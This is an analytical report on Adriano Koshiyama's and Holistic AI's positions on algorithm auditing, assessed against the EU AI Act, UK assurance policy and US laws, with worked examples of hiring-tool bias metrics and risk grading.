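# Adriano Koshiyama on AI risk management under the EU AI Act, UK assurance policy and US law

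## Who is Adriano Koshiyama, and what is the basic position?

Adriano Koshiyama is a computer scientist and the co-founder and co-chief executive of Holistic AI, a company that sells software and audits for managing the risks of artificial intelligence. Koshiyama holds a doctorate from University College London (UCL) and is an honorary research fellow there, according to the company's profile, *Adriano Koshiyama*. Since 2021 Koshiyama has argued, nearly always with co-authors, that firms will have to show that their algorithms are sound, much as they already do with their accounts, and that a new industry will develop to do the checking.

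Koshiyama has a first degree in economics and had worked in data science for seven years, in retail, finance, recruitment and research, according to an older conference biography, FStech's *Speaker profile*. Holistic AI says Koshiyama also did AI research at the bank Goldman Sachs and spent time at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, during the doctorate. Koshiyama sits on an expert group on AI risk and accountability at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries whose AI principles are widely used.

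Holistic AI credits Koshiyama with more than 70 papers and calls him "responsible for the early research on AI auditing". That description goes too far, because the Gender Shades project, which Koshiyama and co-authors cite, tested commercial face-analysis systems for bias in 2018, two years before Holistic AI existed.

### The company

Koshiyama founded Holistic AI in 2020 with Emre Kazim, his co-chief executive and co-author on most of the work discussed here. The FStech biography describes the company as an "Algorithm Auditing and Assurance company". Its 2026 home page, *AI Governance that Accelerates Transformation*, offers an "enterprise AI governance platform", of which auditing is now one part. The software connects to a client's cloud accounts and code stores and lists the AI systems running there, including unregistered ones. It runs more than 40 tests for faults such as bias and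 leaks of private data, and files the results as evidence of compliance. A newer line, Guardian Agents, monitors a client's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) and can block actions that break the client's policy.

Holistic AI lists some services for particular laws, including EU AI Act readiness, the New York City bias audit and an audit under the EU Digital Services Act. A longer version of the list adds two Colorado laws.

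The firm has offices in Palo Alto and London. In June, Holistic AI (2026) announced that Vahé Torossian, a former Microsoft vice president, was joining its board, and named eBay, Unilever, GSK and the insurer Mapfre among its customers. Also in 2026, the market-research firm Gartner ranked it a "Challenger", below the top class of "Leader", in Gartner's first comparison of AI governance platforms. Holistic AI says it had the highest score of 13 vendors for risk and compliance, 3.90 out of 5. It also cites Gartner's estimate that the whole market is worth about $492 million a year now and will exceed $1 billion by 2030. That is still very small compared with financial auditing, to which Koshiyama and co-authors liken the trade.

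### The position

An early statement of the position is *Familiar methods can help to ensure trustworthy AI*, which Koshiyama wrote with Kazim and Philip Treleaven, also of UCL. It was posted on the OECD's website OECD.AI on 10 August 2021. Their central claim was that, as with financial audits, "eventually governments, businesses and society will require algorithm audits", meaning formal assurance that an algorithm is legal, ethical and safe.

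The three authors argued that there will soon be "billions" of algorithms, many of them making decisions in real time with hardly any human involvement. Scandals have already led to new laws and bans. In the 2010s people worried about data, and the response was data protection. Now they worry about how algorithms behave, and governments and firms will need procedures and standards for that too. They expected an industry to form to apply these standards, with its own trained staff and tools, followed by certificates for systems or the engineers who build them. Insurance would come last, because an insurer can price a policy on an algorithm only after someone has measured its risks.

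Koshiyama's writing on algorithm audits mixes recommendation with forecast. In 2021 Koshiyama, Treleaven and Kazim called compulsory official audits "one option", and a few lines later predicted that society would require them. In *Towards algorithm auditing*, published in *Royal Society Open Science* in 2024, Koshiyama, Kazim and colleagues still expected audits to become "increasingly" a legal requirement. Two months later, in an OECD.AI post with the same main title, Koshiyama and three co-authors wrote that algorithm audits "are becoming the norm in AI". Yet they named only two laws that had made such audits compulsory, one for hiring tools in a single American city and one for online platforms in the EU, and did not list the EU AI Act. By their own account, the forecast that the law would require audits had come true in only two places, so "the norm" was premature.

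The comparison with accounting also has a weakness. An accountant checks a company's books against rules that the profession settled long ago, but no such rules exist for much of what an algorithm does, least of all for whether it is "ethical". Koshiyama and co-authors partly concede this when they write in the 2024 post that the success of audits depends on how well the field standardises them. They also define assurance more narrowly than the slogan "legal, ethical and safe" suggests, as a declaration that a system conforms to standards fixed in advance, and they warn that passing one check does not prove compliance with every relevant law. This narrower definition is much easier to defend, because no single audit could establish everything the slogan promises.

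### The basic terms, in one example

Suppose a software company sells a tool that scores job applications, and a supermarket chain uses it to shortlist cashiers. Under the EU AI Act, the software company is the provider because it develops the system and puts it on the market, and the supermarket chain is the deployer because it uses the system in its work. The Act gives each company its own duties.

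How strict those duties are depends on the system's risk tier, which a law or a firm assigns according to the harm the system could do. The trade magazine Professional Security gives job applicant screening, loan decisions and medical diagnosis as examples of high-risk uses under the EU Act. The supermarket's spam filter would be in the lowest tier.

An audit examines a system, its data or the process behind it to find and measure risks and check them against a stated standard. A bias audit of the scoring tool compares its results for different groups. Say 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool shortlists 50 of the men and 35 of the women. The women's rate is 70% of the men's. Under the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's four-fifths rule, anything below 80% points to adverse impact, as this result does. In *Is it enough to audit recruitment algorithms for bias?*, an OECD.AI post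 of September 2022, Koshiyama and co-authors called this the most widely used measure. They argued that an employer should also consider auditing a tool's transparency, robustness and handling of personal data.

Assurance is the declaration, backed by evidence, that the system meets the standard. The supermarket might fix the tool, have an auditor test it again, and then tell applicants and regulators that it meets the four-fifths rule. That declaration wouldn't cover whether applicants' personal details are safe, because nobody checked that. Koshiyama and co-authors often use "audit" for the whole process, from documenting a system to vouching for it. It is clearer to separate "audit" from "assurance", because a firm can have an audit and fail it.

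### The rules in question

Koshiyama and co-authors write mainly about five sets of rules:

- The EU AI Act of 2024 sorts AI systems into four classes of risk and, as Anulekha Nandi of the Observer Research Foundation summarises it, requires risk assessments of high-risk systems before they reach the market and throughout their life.
- The EU Digital Services Act makes the largest online platforms submit to outside audits of how they deal with risks such as illegal content and disinformation.
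- UK assurance policy rests on a roadmap that a government body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), published in December 2021, with the aim of growing a market of firms that check AI systems.
- New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit every year of automated tools that employers use to judge candidates in the city, with a public summary of the results.
- US state laws are narrower and more varied: Illinois requires employers to tell candidates when AI judges their video interviews, for instance, while Colorado has passed one law on insurers' use of algorithms and another on high-risk AI.

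### The sources, and how far they show Koshiyama's own view

Koshiyama seldom writes alone, so it is hard to attribute a given sentence to one person. The 2024 paper lists Koshiyama first among 22 authors, including people from Cisco, Unilever, the UK tax authority and the CDEI. It is still the best single guide to Koshiyama's position, because large parts of the 2021 post reappear in it almost word for word, including the forecast about financial audits and a closing proposal for a tool that would approve low-risk applications and send high-risk ones to review. Koshiyama made the same claims twice, three years apart and with different teams, so it is reasonable to treat them as settled convictions.

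Other papers give weaker evidence of Koshiyama's own views. Koshiyama is the last of six authors on *Overview and commentary of the CDEI's extended roadmap* (Barrance, Kazim and colleagues, 2022). Much of that article summarises what the CDEI wants, including checks that are free of conflicts of interest, and summarising a policy is not the same as endorsing it. Koshiyama is also the second author, after Kazim, of *Systematizing Audit in Algorithmic Recruitment*, a 2021 paper on auditing recruitment software. An August 2026 review of audit studies, *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, includes it among its documents. "Koshiyama and co-authors" is the fair label for views from any of these papers.

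The three OECD.AI posts are shorter and more direct. The OECD's author page dates them to August 2021, September 2022 and July 2024, and they carry a disclaimer that the opinions are the authors' and not the OECD's. Kazim co-wrote all three. The 2022 post is also partly promotional, since its authors refer New York employers to a Holistic AI quiz on whether the city's law applies to them. Another OECD.AI post, from December 2023, describes the same New York and EU audit laws, but it is by Siddhant Chatterjee, Airlie Hilliard and Gulley, not Koshiyama.

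When Koshiyama appears alone, the subject is usually something else. One solo article, *Are data scientists obsolete in the agentic era?*, is about how AI agents are affecting data scientists' jobs. In a 2023 FF News video, *Two organisations at the heart of AI development in insurance*, Koshiyama and Luis Aranda of the OECD discussed data leaks and cyber security at the conference stand of Mapfre, a Holistic AI customer.

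The fullest recent statement of the position is the post of 4 July 2024. Koshiyama has made public appearances since then. Holistic AI (2024) lists an interview with the trade site AiThority on 17 December of that year, and Koshiyama was among the speakers at the HumanX conference in 2025. But Kazim has lately done much of the public speaking for the company, on a podcast of the law firm Wilson Sonsini in October 2025 and in a company interview with Torossian in 2026. The July 2024 post is also dated. It came out four weeks before the EU AI Act entered into force, and in it Koshiyama and co-authors based a prediction about compulsory insurance on a proposed EU directive on AI liability that the European Commission dropped in 2025.

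Company pages without a named author are evidence of what Holistic AI sells, but they need careful reading. The company's home page shows the highest fine under the EU AI Act, €35 million or 7% of turnover, directly above the date when the duties for high-risk systems begin, 2 December 2027. Under Article 99, that fine is for banned practices, and the maximum fine for breaching the high-risk duties is €15 million or 3% of turnover.

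All of this material comes from people with something to gain, or from their co-authors. Holistic AI would have more to sell if audits became compulsory, and Gartner linked regulation to sales in the title of its February 2026 market forecast, *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms*. This interest matters most when judging the forecasts of "exponential growth" in auditing and the advice to employers to audit more than the law requires. It matters less for the definitions. Koshiyama and co-authors also took some positions that go against this interest. In the 2024 paper, they proposed requiring only a checklist for low-risk systems, with no outside oversight, and objected that treating whole sectors as high-risk could make even a simple healthcare booking chatbot too expensive to run.

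## How does Koshiyama think AI risk should be graded, and does the EU AI Act do it that way?

Koshiyama and co-authors think that neither a system's sector nor its use is enough to grade its risk. They want firms to look for unforeseen harms as well as those they can name in advance. The EU AI Act grades mostly by use, which is closer to their view than their 2024 paper suggests, because the approach they criticize most there, grading by sector alone, never became EU law.

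### The Act's tiers and dates

The European Commission's public overview, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The high-risk level has two groups with different starting dates.

| Tier | Examples | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring, emotion recognition at work, "nudification" apps | 2 February 2025 (nudification and child abuse material: 2 December 2026) |
| High-risk: listed uses (Annex III) | CV sorting, exam scoring, credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
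| High-risk: regulated products (Annex I) | AI in robot-assisted surgery | 2 August 2028 |
| Transparency duties | Chatbots, AI-generated images | 2 August 2026 |
| Minimal | Spam filters | No duties specific to the tier |

Annex III lists sensitive uses in areas such as education, employment, policing and public services. The product group covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if EU product law requires an outside body to check that product before sale.

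General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have separate rules, which began to apply on 2 August 2025. The Act regulates these models by capability because a model with thousands of uses is hard to grade by use, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025; timeline updated October 2026). The most capable models can carry what the Act calls "systemic risk", meaning harm on the scale of a whole market or society. A CV sorter built on such a model is still a high-risk system, because its use determines its tier.

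The high-risk deadlines were originally 2 August 2026 for listed uses and 2 August 2027 for products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, moved the first back by 16 months and the second by a year. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first original deadline. Its preamble gives late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities as the reasons for the delay. The European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

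If a provider puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk duties apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A provider of hiring software therefore has a reason to release it before December 2027 and then avoid significant changes to its design.

### The argument against grading by sector

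In section 7.3 of *Towards algorithm auditing*, Koshiyama and colleagues begin their argument with two ways of identifying high-risk AI, which they attribute to the European Commission's February 2020 White Paper on AI and Germany's Data Ethics Commission. One is by sector, with healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector counted as high-risk. The other is by use, so a system is high-risk if its use is likely to cause injury, death or other significant damage.

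Their case against sectors runs as follows:

1. The sectors on the list have only one thing in common, which is that decisions in them affect people.
2. That is a very broad test, and it treats everything in a sector alike.
3. Firms under such a test will avoid risk, and automation will become expensive.
4. A simple booking chatbot could become uneconomic merely "because it falls under healthcare".
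5. Medical AI that is risky but could save lives will also suffer.
6. Grading by sector will therefore stifle innovation.

The reasoning is sound but incomplete. A law that put every healthcare AI system in its top tier would impose costs on a booking chatbot far out of proportion to its risk. But Koshiyama and colleagues give no figures for those costs, and they needed to show that someone was proposing such a law.

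The White Paper set a single test with two conditions: both the sector and the particular use had to be risky. To explain the second condition, the Commission gave an example much like Koshiyama and colleagues' chatbot, four years before their paper came out. It wrote that a flaw in a hospital's appointment scheduling system would not normally justify legislation. Koshiyama and colleagues presented the two conditions as rival tests. The paper's age may partly explain the mistake, since a version was circulating in 2021 and section 7.3 does not discuss the Act's own tiers.

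### The chatbot under the final Act

Suppose a public hospital puts a chatbot on its website. A patient types that she needs an eye appointment, the chatbot offers three free slots, and she picks one.

This chatbot is not high-risk as a product. Software that only books appointments is not a medical device, although software that diagnoses patients can be. The Omnibus also narrowed the safety-component test. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows a new paragraph in Article 6 that excludes AI used only for purposes such as user assistance, convenience or service efficiency. The exclusion does not cover a system whose failure would endanger health.

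The hospital's chatbot is not a listed use either. Healthcare is not one of the areas in Annex III. The nearest entry, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, covers AI that public authorities use to "evaluate the eligibility" of people for essential public services, including healthcare. A chatbot that offers open appointment slots to whoever asks does not assess eligibility. Patients must still be told that they are dealing with a machine. The Omnibus did not delay that duty, as Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, pointed out to banks that have chatbots.

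Small changes to the chatbot can alter the result. Say it also checks that the patient has attached a referral letter, without which the hospital will not see her. That is arguably part of deciding eligibility, so the chatbot may now be on the list. But Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm and meets one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
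- it improves the result of work that a person has already finished;
- it looks for patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing human judgement;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

Checking for an attachment is a narrow procedural task. The provider would have to write down its reasons and register the system in an EU database. The Omnibus shortened the registration form but still requires registration.

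If the chatbot asks about symptoms and decides who is seen first, it is probably high-risk because it prioritises access to care. According to the European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples, a system that only identifies people in need of preventive care falls outside the eligibility entry, provided nobody uses its output to "prioritise, exclude or otherwise influence access". The exemption in Article 6(3) is unlikely to apply to the chatbot because it never covers profiling, which in EU data protection law includes using personal data to evaluate someone's health.

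The Act therefore treats three chatbots in the same hospital differently, according to what each one does. The objection about cost still applies, but less strongly, because a small provider must still pay someone to work out whether its chatbot is high-risk. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines with examples by 2 February 2026. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) appeared only in May, and consultation on them ran until 23 June, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*.

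Koshiyama and colleagues have a stronger case on medical AI proper, much of which does fall in the high-risk tier because it is a regulated product. The European Parliament and Council conceded in 2026 that the burden of compliance was "heavier than expected", but they attributed this to the delays and did not criticise the tiers.

### Unintended harms and the risk matrix

Koshiyama and colleagues object to grading by use because it is unclear how anyone could assess unintended consequences. They give this objection only one sentence, but it is the better of their two. A provider grades a hiring tool by its intended purpose, so the grade leaves out any effect that nobody had in mind.

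They give no example, but the Act's history contains a good one. The 2024 text banned eight practices, but not apps that make fake nude pictures of real people. Such apps then spread, and the Omnibus added a ninth ban to cover them, which took effect more than two years after the Act entered into force. Similarly, the Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, and Parliament and the Council had to add one.

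The Act has some ways to deal with unexpected risks. Providers of high-risk systems must consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse" and keep looking for new risks after release. The Commission can also add uses to Annex III without a new law, though only within the areas already listed there. But most of these provisions apply to systems already graded as high-risk, so a harm from a system in the minimal tier may go unnoticed for longer.

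Koshiyama and colleagues propose sorting risks in two directions at once, into known and unknown and into technical and non-technical. Their matrix, slightly shortened, looks like this:

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Technical** | Bias, safety, explainability, accessibility, data protection | Breakdowns, the form a hack will take |
| **Non-technical** | Governance, oversight, whistleblowing, lack of training | Loss of trust, damage to reputation, psychological and social effects, loss of skills |

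Audits and impact assessments deal with known risks. For unknown risks, the authors recommend red teaming, in which testers act as attackers and look for weaknesses nobody anticipated. The authors accept that some risks will still remain unknown.

The matrix is quite useful for the simple booking chatbot. A hospital would check whether the chatbot protects what patients type about their health and whether people with poor eyesight can use it, and would have someone attack it to test it. The hospital might also consider what would happen if the system failed after the receptionists had forgotten how to run the diary by hand. The Act's high-risk rules require none of this for such a chatbot.

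But the matrix sorts risks by kind rather than grading them, so a fatal error and a trivial one could sit in the same box. A regulator needs to know which systems are dangerous enough to justify the cost of oversight. "Unknown" is also a loose label for risks the authors have just named. They seem to mean risks whose timing and form are hard to predict. And red teaming suits hacks much better than loss of skills, which might take years to show. The matrix would work as a supplement to the Act's tiers but could not replace them.

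### A triage for firms

Koshiyama and co-authors described a simpler tool for the grading itself in a 2021 post on the OECD website. A firm's own developers would sort applications into three risk classes before deployment. Low-risk applications could go ahead, medium-risk ones would need more information and mitigation, and high-risk ones would go to review.

In this approach, as in the Act, the effort grows with the risk. But it has no prohibited tier or fixed list, and it sets no thresholds between its three classes. The firm decides what counts as high risk, so it can use its judgement but can also rate its risks too optimistically.

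The larger difference is in whose losses count. An algorithm that trades shares for a bank could lose a great deal of money before anyone stops it, so a sensible bank would class it as high-risk and review it first. Similarly, the 2024 paper's table of typical applications pairs trading with much deeper inspection than recruitment. The Act reverses this order. It classes recruitment tools as high-risk and does not list share trading in Annex III. Financial regulators have their own rules for trading algorithms, but the AI Act places no high-risk duties on this one.

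The Act's test concerns harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, while Koshiyama and colleagues open their paper with companies' fear of "major financial or reputational damage". A firm that used only the triage might approve a hiring tool that wrongly rejects good applicants because those errors don't harm the firm. Firms in the EU would have to apply the legal tiers first and could then use the triage for whatever the law doesn't cover.

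### The 2022 commentary on the draft Act

Koshiyama was also one of eight authors who commented on the Act in draft. *Proposed EU AI Act* (Kazim, Güçlütürk and colleagues, 2022) examines the "compromise text" that the Presidency of the Council, the body of member-state governments, issued in November 2021. Koshiyama helped conceive the article but did not lead the writing.

The commentary predicted that the "high risk" tier would prove too broad in practice, and that risk would have to be judged "by reference to the task set for an AI" rather than by the mere presence of AI. Article 6(3) largely meets that concern by exempting narrow and preparatory tasks. The draft had also added insurance to the high-risk list, including premiums, underwriting and claims. The authors thought this reasonable but wondered whether the law would end up having to name every application. The final Act still lists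 high-risk uses, but its insurance entry is narrower and covers only risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance.

This is hard to reconcile with the 2024 paper. In 2022 the authors wanted a test based on the task, and they doubted that anyone could assess a system's impact without knowing its use. Two years later Koshiyama and colleagues objected to grading by use. The two positions are compatible only if use is one necessary part of the grade. They probably believe this, but neither text says so.

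Kazim and colleagues welcomed the draft's exemption for general-purpose systems, but also argued that much of the risk lay in these systems and that someone should monitor them throughout their life. The Act's chapter on general-purpose models largely addresses this concern.

Other concerns fared less well:

- **National security.** The authors called the term extremely vague and feared that states would use the exemption for mass surveillance. The final Act keeps the exemption. It is limited to systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, but it applies to private contractors as well as to the state.
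- **Small firms.** They wanted a financial threshold that would exempt most start-ups. The Act has none, although the Omnibus now lets all small and medium-sized firms use a simplified quality management system.
- **Research.** They supported an exemption for research but warned that firms might disguise products as research. The final text requires research to be the "sole purpose" and does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, which closes part of the gap.
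- **Manipulation.** They found the ban on manipulative AI ambiguous and asked when a system "materially" distorts behaviour. The final wording gives an answer: when it appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to one they would not otherwise have taken. It keeps the phrase "reasonably likely", to which they had objected, and leaves "significant harm" undefined.

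The legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act still overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus changes are "more cosmetic than real" because they only give the EU more time. She objects to how heavy the duties are, whereas Koshiyama and colleagues worry about which systems the duties apply to. The two complaints are connected because misgrading a system costs a firm more when the duties are heavy.

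Raposo is mostly right about the uses in Annex III, because the list and the Article 6(3) exemption are unchanged and the main change is the date. Her verdict is too harsh for products, because the Omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component, took machinery out of the Act's direct high-risk requirements, and required the Commission to write equivalent ones into machinery law by August 2028.

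## What does Koshiyama say firms should do to govern, test and monitor their AI?

Koshiyama and co-authors want a firm to document each AI system, measure its risks, fix what it can and then declare which standard the system meets. The firm should keep measuring risks for as long as the system is in use. They give detailed advice on what to measure but much less on who decides whether a result is good enough. A firm that followed all of their advice would still have further obligations under the EU AI Act.

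### The four stages, applied to the hiring tool

*Towards algorithm auditing* divides the work into development, assessment, mitigation and assurance. In the earlier example, the tool that scores job applications for a supermarket shortlists 50 of 100 men but only 35 of 100 women.

During development, the software company records where its training data came from, how it prepared the data and why it chose this model over others. Koshiyama and colleagues also suggest a statement of intention, in which the designer states beforehand what the algorithm should do. This takes little effort and helps the auditor a lot, provided the claim is specific enough to test, such as "predicts who will stay for a year" rather than "finds the best people".

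Assessment measures the system against the risk verticals, the kinds of risk that an audit measures separately. The paper has four:

- bias, or unfair treatment of people or groups;
- robustness, or how well the system performs and resists attack;
- privacy, or the risk that personal or critical data will leak;
- explainability, or whether users and developers can understand the system's decisions.

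In the July 2024 OECD.AI post, Koshiyama and colleagues list a fifth risk, efficacy, meaning that a system may do its intended job badly, especially on new data. The paper treats accuracy as part of robustness. The longer list is better because a hiring tool could withstand every attack and still pick poor cashiers.

Mitigation can start before, during or after training. To reduce bias, the software company could give the records of successful women more weight in the training data, train the model under a fairness constraint, or adjust the finished model's borderline decisions. The last method is risky for an American employer because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids altering the results of employment tests on the basis of sex. The paper tells firms to consider the applicable law when they choose explainability methods, but lists the bias methods without this warning.

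Assurance follows a second round of tests. The company combines the results with its governance and impact assessments and keeps the documents as an audit trail.

### A trade-off in numbers

The second round of testing matters because a fix in one vertical can make another worse. Koshiyama and colleagues illustrate this with a chart that plots each configuration of a model by its accuracy and its statistical parity difference, which is one group's rate of favourable decisions minus the other's. They require a difference between -0.1 and 0.1 and an accuracy of at least 0.53, and only three configurations meet both limits.

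The supermarket's tool would fail, because 0.35 minus 0.50 is -0.15. It also fails the four-fifths rule, but the two tests can disagree. If the tool shortlisted 10% of men and 4% of women, the difference would be only -0.06, well within the limits, even though women would be shortlisted at 40% of the rate for men. The figures illustrate a method but are poor targets. A limit of 0.1 is far too loose for jobs with many applicants and few places. The accuracy limit is also low, since tossing a coin would give 0.5 if half the applicants were suitable.

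Koshiyama and colleagues say the algorithm's designer should set the limits by talking to the business and the end users and reviewing the field's standards, regulations and best practice. They say the right balance depends on the use, the jurisdiction and the firm's values and appetite for risk. For a hiring tool, the end users are recruiters, so the designer doesn't have to consult the applicants, who suffer from the errors. Three configurations meet the limits, so someone still has to choose between them.

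Some of the trade-offs are less severe than they look. In another of the paper's examples, the designer drops every variable whose importance to the model falls below 0.025, cutting the number of variables from 20 to 8. The model becomes easier to explain and uses less personal data, though the authors warn that it may also become easier to reverse-engineer. In a third example, a mortgage model never received the applicant's sex, yet income mattered significantly more to its judgements on women than on men. A firm that only deleted the "sex" column would have missed this difference.

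### Who decides, and who is liable

Koshiyama and colleagues separate technical from non-technical governance. Technical governance makes the system traceable through metrics and records for each vertical. Non-technical governance covers who makes decisions, who needs training, where a human stays involved, and how the system affects society and the environment.

For the hiring tool, non-technical governance would establish who at the software company can stop a release, whether the supermarket's recruiters know they may overrule a score, and who pays if a rejected applicant sues. The paper raises the last question but doesn't answer it, leaving the duties of the buyer, designer, coder, tester and operator to future work. It suggests product safety law as a model, in which the manufacturer has the main obligations and retailers have lesser ones.

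This is the least developed part of the advice. A firm could follow all the technical advice, find that its tool was harming people and still have nobody with the authority to switch it off.

### Seven levels of access

How much an auditor can find out depends on how much the firm discloses. Writers on the subject usually distinguish "black-box" from "white-box" audits, but Koshiyama and colleagues describe seven levels:

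| Level | What the auditor can use | Typical application | Suggested oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Process | Checklists and documents only | Sales forecasting | Guidelines |
| 2. Model | The model, with made-up inputs | Cyber security | External audit or certification |
| 3. Input | Also the real input data | Recruitment | External audit |
| 4. Outcome | Also the true outcomes | Credit scoring | External audit |
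| 5. Parameters | Also the model's settings, which the auditor can change | Facial recognition | External audit |
| 6. Learning goal | Also the objective the model was trained on | Algorithmic trading | Internal or external audit |
| 7. White-box | Everything | Self-driving vehicle | Internal audit |

The step from level 3 to level 4 matters a great deal for hiring. At level 3, the auditor of the supermarket's tool sees that it shortlists 50 men and 35 women, but not who would have been good at the job. Suppose 50 of the 100 men are suitable, and the tool shortlists 80% of those and 20% of the rest. Two quite different situations would produce the women's figure:

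- 50 of the women are suitable, and the tool shortlists 60% of them and 10% of the rest. That makes 30 plus 5.
- 25 of the women are suitable, and the tool shortlists 80% of them and 20% of the rest. That makes 20 plus 15.

In the first case, the tool overlooks suitable women more often than suitable men. In the second, it treats suitable men and women alike, and it also treats unsuitable men and women alike. The paper measures this with the average odds difference, which is the average of the gap between the groups in false positives (unsuitable people shortlisted) and the gap in true positives (suitable people shortlisted). It is -0.15 in the first case and zero in the second. An auditor needs level 4 to calculate it, yet the table pairs recruitment with level 3. Even level 4 may not be enough in practice, because the supermarket never learns how the people it rejected would have performed.

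Koshiyama and colleagues want oversight to increase with risk, from a checklist with no oversight for low-risk systems to white-box access with "full oversight" for the riskiest. But they consider white-box access more appropriate for internal auditors or in-house consultants, because outsiders would need agreements on confidentiality, data and intellectual property. The riskiest systems may therefore get their closest inspection from people who are less independent of the firm.

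The paper offers most of a solution, since it says that outside auditors can work at level 6, which gives an almost accurate picture of a system without exposing much intellectual property. A maker of self-driving cars could have its own staff inspect everything and an outsider repeat the main tests at level 6. This would be a sensible reading of "full oversight", though the paper doesn't propose it.

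### Monitoring after release

Continuous monitoring means measuring a system's performance and risks while people are using it. For the deployment stage, the paper lists detection of concept drift, live bias metrics and limits on how often users can query the system. Concept drift occurs when the pattern a model learned no longer holds. For example, if applicants start writing their applications with chatbots, a hiring tool can infer much less about them from good prose.

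The results would go on a dashboard with traffic-light colours. In everyday use, green means high performance, amber satisfactory and red poor. In an audit, green means the system performs well and complies with the rules, amber means it performs badly but complies, and red means it does not comply. Executives can read the colours quickly, but they don't show how close a system is to its limit. Bias figures of 0.09 and 0.01 could both be green. The paper also gives no minimum number of cases for changing a colour, and in a store with a dozen applicants a week the figure would vary widely by chance.

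Firms that use dashboards still need audits. In the July 2024 post, Koshiyama and colleagues write that firms should repeat audits periodically, particularly after they update or redevelop a system, but do not say how often.

The 2021 OECD post defined auditing as "assessing, mitigating, and assuring" an algorithm's safety, legality and ethics. The 2024 paper replaced "mitigating" with "monitoring", which puts more weight on what happens after release. The change in substance is small, because the 2021 post already recommended real-time auditing and the 2024 paper keeps mitigation as one of its four stages.

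### What the EU AI Act adds

Article 9 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to run a risk management system throughout the AI system's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, evaluate them under normal use and foreseeable misuse, and take measures against them. Schuett (2022), who analysed the draft Act in *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, described the article as a backup, because it makes the provider find the risks that the Act's other requirements leave in place and reduce them to an acceptable level.

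Article 72 requires the provider to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on how the system performs after sale. Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021), in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, discussed the same duty when it was Article 61 of the draft. They regarded it and the provider's pre-sale conformity assessment as a form of auditing under another name.

Koshiyama and colleagues' method covers much of this ground, since it also repeats its tests and continues after release. But a software company that followed only the paper would still lack several things:

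- **A decision on the remaining risk.** Under Article 9, the provider must judge that whatever risk remains is acceptable. It must first try to design a risk out, and then control what it cannot remove. The paper offers a menu of fixes with no such order.
- **Thresholds set in advance.** The Act requires tests against metrics and thresholds that the provider defined beforehand. The paper's example has limits, but no rule about when to set them.
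- **Attention to children.** The provider must consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. Supermarkets hire plenty of 16- and 17-year-olds.
- **A plan that includes the deployer.** The supermarket holds the data on who applied and who got the job, so the software company needs a way to obtain it. It must also report serious incidents to the authorities.

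The paper is more specific than the Act about measurement. Schuett called the draft Act's requirements "fairly vague", and Mökander and colleagues wanted lawmakers to turn vague concepts into verifiable criteria. Neither the Act nor the paper specifies how much bias is too much in a hiring tool. European standards could help, but most of those for high-risk systems are late, and for now the software company must choose a limit and defend it.

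Before the Act passed, Holistic AI was offering its platform as a way to comply with the risk management duties. The company said on its web page that the Act would require organisations "based in the EU or deploying AI systems within it" to have a risk management framework. That is much too broad, because Article 9 applies only to providers of high-risk systems.

### Certification and insurance

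Koshiyama and colleagues suggest certificates for whole systems, for engineers, for one area such as privacy, and for a "responsible AI officer" modelled on the data protection officer. Some of these would be much more useful to a buyer than others. A certified engineer can build a biased tool, and a system's certificate may be out of date after the next update. The authors leave open who would issue certificates and whether the issuer should be separate from the auditor.

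The 2024 paper said only that insurance might become a significant requirement for firms that automate. In the OECD.AI post two months later, Koshiyama and colleagues predicted compulsory indemnity insurance for high-risk sectors or uses, "in line with requirements under the EU AI Liability Directive".

There were no such requirements. The directive was only a proposal, which the European Commission published in September 2022. It would have helped injured people obtain evidence and prove that an AI system had caused their loss. It would have required the Commission to consider the need for insurance in a later review, but would not have obliged anyone to buy it. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so that October.

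Firms still have reasons to insure themselves. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software, applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. It deals with injury, property damage and data loss, so it would not help an applicant wrongly rejected by a hiring tool, and it doesn't make insurance compulsory. The argument that insurers need audits to price a policy is still plausible, but the legal basis for the 2024 forecast no longer exists.

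### Language models and agents

The 2024 paper focuses mostly on models that make one kind of decision, such as whether to shortlist someone. Koshiyama's more recent research covers language models, which produce open-ended text, and AI agents.

*MPF* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2025), with Koshiyama as last author, describes a way to reduce bias in a language model already in use, without retraining it. The method mixes answers written from several perspectives until their overall tone matches a chosen baseline. One of the team's two baselines treated universities equally, and the other copied human resources professionals, who favoured top universities. The model's answers came close to both. The method can therefore reproduce a human prejudice as well as remove one, and the result depends on who chooses the baseline.

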